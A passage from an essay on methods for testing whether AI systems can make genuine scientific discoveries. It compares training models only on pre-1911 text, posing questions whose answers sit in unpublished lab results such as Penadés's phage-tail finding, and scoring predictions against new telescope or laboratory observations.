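| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The model was probably both recalling the history of science and using the names to work out what the quantities were. Recall would explain why it still did well on relativity with the names disguised, since the formula is recognisable whatever the letters are. But disguising the names also made the model do much worse on the invented cases, which it can't have read about, so recall can't be the whole explanation. Five cases, tried 12 times each, are too few to separate the two effects.

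Disguise is therefore unreliable, because it can fail to hide a famous result and it can remove information that a scientist would have had. An evaluator would do better to keep the discovery out of the training data, use an unpublished discovery, or ask for a prediction that later observations can check.

### Training only on the past

Demis Hassabis has proposed the best-known test of the first kind. He asked in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, whether an AI could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. In February 2026 he proposed a more specific version, in which the developer would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said,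 according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The system can request experiments, and experts supply the results of those that were possible at the time. This is an improvement, because a test based only on reading can't show whether the system can choose what to measure.

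The date needs care. Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model with a 1911 cutoff might therefore have read the beginning of the solution. Fortunately, the 1911 calculation was wrong in a way that helps the examiner. For light that just grazes the Sun, the two formulas are

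1911: angle = 2GM / (c²R)

1915: angle = 4GM / (c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. With modern values, the first gives 0.87 arcseconds and the second 1.75. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) A model that repeats Einstein's paper will give the lower figure, and one that has found the full theory will give the higher one.

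The other classic check, Mercury's orbit, is weaker. The orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity predicts this excess, but astronomers already knew the figure in the 1880s, so a system could adjust a formula until it matched.

### What the models trained on old text can do

Several groups have now built models of this kind. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compare their model, TypewriterLM, with four others. The science score below comes from multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25%. The recall score is the share of well-known events before the cutoff that a model dated and described correctly.

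| Model | Text ends in | Parameters | School science | Past events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, gets 77.4% on the science questions.

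GPT-1900 has come closest to taking Hassabis's test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained it on text from before 1900 in a project called Machina Mirabilis, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*, Hla told the model about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that 19th-century physics can't explain. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and it mostly failed, often by imitating the phrasing of old physics books.

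One good sentence among many bad ones is poor evidence of discovery, because whoever reads the answers knows which sentence to look for. Hla also made the hard part of the test easier by giving the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains the central idea of general relativity.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version of the model, describes extra training on physics texts, followed by reinforcement learning on observations that contradict 19th-century physics. The people who design the rewards know how physicists resolved those contradictions, so the rewards may teach the model some modern physics even if the training text contains none.

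Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, ran a more modest test that may be more useful. They showed Talkie a few short programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. The task is unfamiliar to a model that has never read about digital computers, and a computer can check the answers. Given a program that shifts each letter of a message forward five places, Talkie wrote one that shifts them back.

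It did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small edits to the examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked, so some successes may have been luck. Still, larger models did better, and an evaluator can plot that improvement, whereas with general relativity every model so far would score zero.

### What leaks in

A date-limited test only works if the training text contains nothing from after the cutoff. Talkie's text is supposed to end in 1930, but the model can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. It can also give a few facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text with software designed to detect anachronisms, but it missed some.

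Leaks come from ordinary features of libraries, such as modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to the way catalogues date journals. A catalogue may list a volume under the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913.

Modern AI tools can also leak modern knowledge into a model trained on old text. Some programs that transcribe scanned pages insert modern facts, and Talkie's builders used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building their model's practice answers from old documents using only words in the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". But a Claude model still helped write some of the questions.

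Checking for leaks is difficult too. One method measures a model's surprise at descriptions of events from different years. Surprise is the number of bits needed to store a description using the model, as in the compression tests, divided by the description's length. It should rise for events after the cutoff, and for these models it does. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, reports a similar rise in other models of older text, whether or not their text ends in 1840. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean.

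The other method is to ask the models direct questions. Luo and colleagues found that the models correctly described at most 0.9% of later events, or 0.1% if they also had to give the right year. But a model that can recall only 6% of the events it was supposed to read about would reveal little of any later material in its training data. The questions are also about famous events, whereas for Hassabis's test, a 1920s encyclopedia article on relativity would do far more damage than a mention of Roosevelt.

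An evaluator could run a better check with a family of models called Ranke-4B. According to daily.dev, researchers at the University of Zurich trained 4-billion-parameter versions with data cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The evaluator could ask the 1913 and 1929 versions the same questions about gravity. The later version's training data should include Einstein's theory. If the earlier version gives similar answers, its training data probably includes the theory too.

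### What too little text does to the test

TypewriterLM learned from about 54 billion tokens of text and Talkie from 260 billion, while modern models of similar size learn from trillions. Much of the old text also contains errors because machines transcribed it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions is only 30% as efficient as training on human ones. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%.

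To see how much training on old text lowered Talkie's performance, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic.

When one of these models fails to find general relativity, we learn almost nothing about whether AI can make discoveries, because a model that gets more than half of a schoolchild's science questions wrong can't be expected to derive it. An evaluator should first check that a modern model of the same size and design can do comparable reasoning on problems it hasn't seen. If it can't, the test is measuring the shortage of text and computing power.

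The old text also differs from what Einstein read. Both collections are entirely or almost entirely in English, but Einstein and most of the physicists he learned from published in German. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text. General relativity also depends on a geometry of curved spaces that Einstein had to learn from a mathematician friend.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Its failures would be more informative. However, leaks would be harder to control in a larger collection, and a better model would make better use of any that remained.

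In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that more text won't be enough. In Einstein's own account of discovery, a scientist jumps from experience to basic principles and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy thinks language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a way of making the jump. He chose general relativity as his example because Einstein had so few observations to explain, which makes the discovery hard to explain as data compression.

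That is a fair objection to using compression as the only test of comprehension, but it doesn't show that models can't jump. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result real conceptual progress because the proof introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it also combined ideas already in the literature. Einstein used other people's ideas too, so his work may differ from the proof only in degree.

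For microbes and stars, I would expect easier targets than relativity to be more informative, and the same method can supply them.

A developer could train a model on text that ends in 1858, give it lists of the dark lines in sunlight and the bright lines from heated elements, and ask what the Sun contains. Kirchhoff and Bunsen answered that question within two years. The model would have even less text to learn from, but the inference it has to make is much smaller.

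### Using a result that nobody has published

The second method lets an evaluator test the best current models without restricting their training data. It requires a laboratory that has made a discovery but has not published it. The evaluator asks the model the question that the laboratory started with.

The best-known case comes from microbiology. In early 2025, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had an unpublished explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents based on Gemini 2.0, to explain how this happens.

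A *phage* is a virus that infects bacteria. Many phages have a head that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. The pieces of DNA that Penadés studies live inside bacteria and travel in a similar way. They can make their own heads but not tails, so they use tails from phages.

Identical pieces of DNA turned up in different species, which was puzzling because a tail fits only certain bacteria. The team had found that the heads can join with tails from different phages, including phages that infect other species. A new tail gives the DNA access to a new host.

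The one-page prompt gave some background, referred to earlier research, and asked how the same pieces of DNA came to be in different species. It didn't include the team's unpublished answer.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system produces and ranks its ideas:

1. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. Another reviews them for errors and checks whether they are new.
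3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often by simulating a debate between scientists, and picks a winner.
4. Other agents combine or improve the best ones, which go back into the competition.

The ranking uses *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. The expected chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

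so a hypothesis that is 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time. The ratings record what the AI judge prefers, which may not be what is true. Gottweis and colleagues did find that higher-rated answers to a set of difficult science questions were more often correct, but those questions had known answers.

After two days, the system returned five ranked ideas about how the DNA spreads:

1. Its heads join with tails from many different phages.
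2. It has flexible ways of inserting itself into a new host's DNA.
3. It has other ways of getting into cells.
4. Helper phages and the environment affect where it can go.
5. It travels by some route that doesn't need phages.

The first idea matched the team's finding. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't. He thought the other four were sensible too, and the team began work on one it hadn't considered.

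### How much did the earlier papers give away?

Penadés and his colleagues had stated in the title of a 2023 paper that this family of DNA "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". (Phage is short for bacteriophage.) *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had been given this paper. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

Given the earlier work, the reasoning takes only a few steps. The DNA travels with borrowed tails, and the tails determine which species it can enter. Since the same DNA is in many species, it probably borrows many kinds of tail. A good student might have suggested this after reading the 2023 paper.

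The experts took longer, though. According to *New Scientist*, they had assumed that the DNA could only take tails from phages in the same cell, and discovered later that it can pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist may have found the answer quickly because it didn't make that assumption, or missed it. Ignoring experts' assumptions could be an advantage, but it would produce a wrong answer whenever those assumptions were right.

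News stories unfairly compared the system's two days with the team's years of work. The team had to find out which idea was true, while the system only had to suggest some. Nobody could have known that the system's first idea was right without the team's experiments.

I think the result is good evidence that the system could connect published facts and pick a promising hypothesis.

It is weak evidence that the system could open up a new domain, because people had already named the objects, found out what the parts do and noticed the puzzle.

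It is also a single case, and a system that is right once in 20 tries would have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first. Gottweis and colleagues describe two other biomedical tests, on leukaemia and liver fibrosis, but three chosen cases don't give a success rate. The people who judged the match also knew the answer, which makes it easier to see a match in a loosely worded idea.

An evaluator could fix most of this by asking 50 laboratories for sealed results. Each laboratory would write down its question and answer before the test. Judges who don't know where each hypothesis came from would compare the system's ideas with those of researchers in neighbouring fields who had read the same page. Laboratories might hesitate to share unpublished work with an AI company, but they could share it in the last weeks before publication, when the risk is lower.

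### Letting new observations decide

The third method uses an experiment or a telescope observation to test whether the system's proposal works, so it needs no hidden answer. Because nobody knows the result beforehand, neither the training data nor the prompt can contain it.

One example from protein design is BindCraft, a program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It designs new proteins to bind to particular targets, using AlphaFold2, a model that predicts a protein's shape. In laboratory tests, 10% to 100% of its designs bound, depending on the target.

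These results don't show much about unfamiliar domains, because AlphaFold2 learned from protein structures that people had spent decades working out. BindCraft is also specialized. If a general-purpose model used it, an evaluator would have to run BindCraft on the same targets without the model to find out what the model contributed.

Binding also tests whether a design works, not whether the model can explain why. To test comprehension, the evaluator could ask the model to predict which of its designs will fail, and why, before the laboratory results are in. A model that understands its designs should make better predictions than one that produced many designs and relied on chance.

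### Finding strange things in the sky

Astronomy has plenty of new observations. In 2025 Alexander Gagliano and colleagues reported in *The Astrophysical Journal* on an exploding star called SN 2023zkd. Software that looks for unusual explosions had flagged it, so astronomers kept watching. It faded as expected, then brightened again months later. Old images showed that the star had been growing brighter for about four years before it exploded. The astronomers concluded that a massive star had probably been spiralling into a black hole, and that the encounter set off the explosion.

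The software flagged the explosion as odd. Detecting anomalies matters in science, and language models did it badly in Yang and colleagues' simulated rooms. But the software did it by comparing the explosion with known ones, using features that people had chosen. People then decided what to observe and worked out the explanation.

A larger search divided the work in the same way. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a program called AnomalyMatch to search 99.6 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in about two and a half days. They checked its top candidates by eye and confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of which nobody had described before. Most were rare objects of known types, such as merging galaxies, but a few dozen fitted no existing class.

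No team of people could have looked through that many images in the time, but AnomalyMatch has no model of any of the objects. It can't predict what a strange galaxy would look like from another angle or explain how the galaxy came to be that way. It would score very high if an evaluator counted discoveries, but zero on a test made up of what-if questions.

General-purpose models can do some of this work with little preparation. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (2025), Stoppa and colleagues gave 15 labelled examples from each of three sky surveys to Google's Gemini. Gemini then distinguished real changes in the sky from image faults with about 93% accuracy and described its reasons. This is efficient learning, but astronomers already knew how to tell the two apart.

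None of these systems proposed a new law or a new kind of object that a telescope then confirmed, as Le Verrier did with Neptune. An evaluator could set a test closer to that with data from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is designed to report millions of changes in the sky every night. A system could predict how a sample of new objects will brighten or fade over the next month, and a computer could score thousands of these predictions without human judgment. The system would have to beat astronomers' existing models, since many of the changes come from well-understood stars.

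### Comparing the three methods

| | Training on the past | Unpublished results | New observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of prior knowledge | Good if nothing leaks | Answer hidden, clues often published | Answer unknown, field well known |
| Main cost | Training a new model | Finding willing laboratories | Experiments or telescope time |
| Sample size so far | A few small models, mostly failures | One well-known case in microbiology | Several protein targets, many sky objects |
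| Main human help | Hints and choice of question | Question, background and judging | Specialised tools, checking and explanation |

Training on the past gives the strongest evidence in principle, because it is the only method that controls what the system knows about a whole field. However, it is also the only method that can't test the best existing models.

Unpublished results are cheapest for the evaluator, because a laboratory has already paid for the research. The score mostly reflects how well a system combines known facts, and it will be too high if the evaluator doesn't check how close published papers came to the answer. A useful control is to give the same page to capable people from outside the laboratory.

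New observations are the best way to check that a result is true, but a narrow sample can mislead. A hundred designs for one protein target are less informative about general ability than ten designs for each of ten targets, because success with one target may depend on something specific to that target.

In all three cases, it is hard to separate the human help from the system's own contribution. The simplest approach is to record everything people supplied, including the question, and then repeat the test with some of it removed. For example, testers could leave the 2023 paper out of Penadés's page, or test Hla's model without the lift. If the system still succeeds, it deserves more of the credit.

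### Domains that people don't know either

The date-limited test is the only one of the three that could put a system in the position of scientists before microbiology or modern astronomy. The domain would be new to the system but familiar to the examiner, who would know which observations to mention and which answer to look for. Hassabis himself told Perrigo that solving a conjecture is less impressive than coming up with a worthy one, and an examiner who asks about the photoelectric effect has already chosen the worthy question for the system.

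In the co-scientist case, one answer was unknown to nearly everyone, but the domain was familiar. The same is true of the protein designs and the exploding star. Most ordinary science consists of new cases and new combinations like these. Success with them is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a system could start a new science.

The few dozen unclassified objects in Hubble's archive come closest to being unfamiliar to everyone. An evaluator could give a system the images, let it request further observations, and score its predictions of what those observations will show. The evaluator wouldn't need to know what the objects are. If the predictions were good, astronomers could ask the system for its explanation and test that too.

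If the predictions were bad, the evaluator could not tell whether the system had missed something, because the objects might have nothing in common or the telescope might not record what matters about them. More observations could eventually settle this, as they did for the stars and, much more slowly, for microbes.
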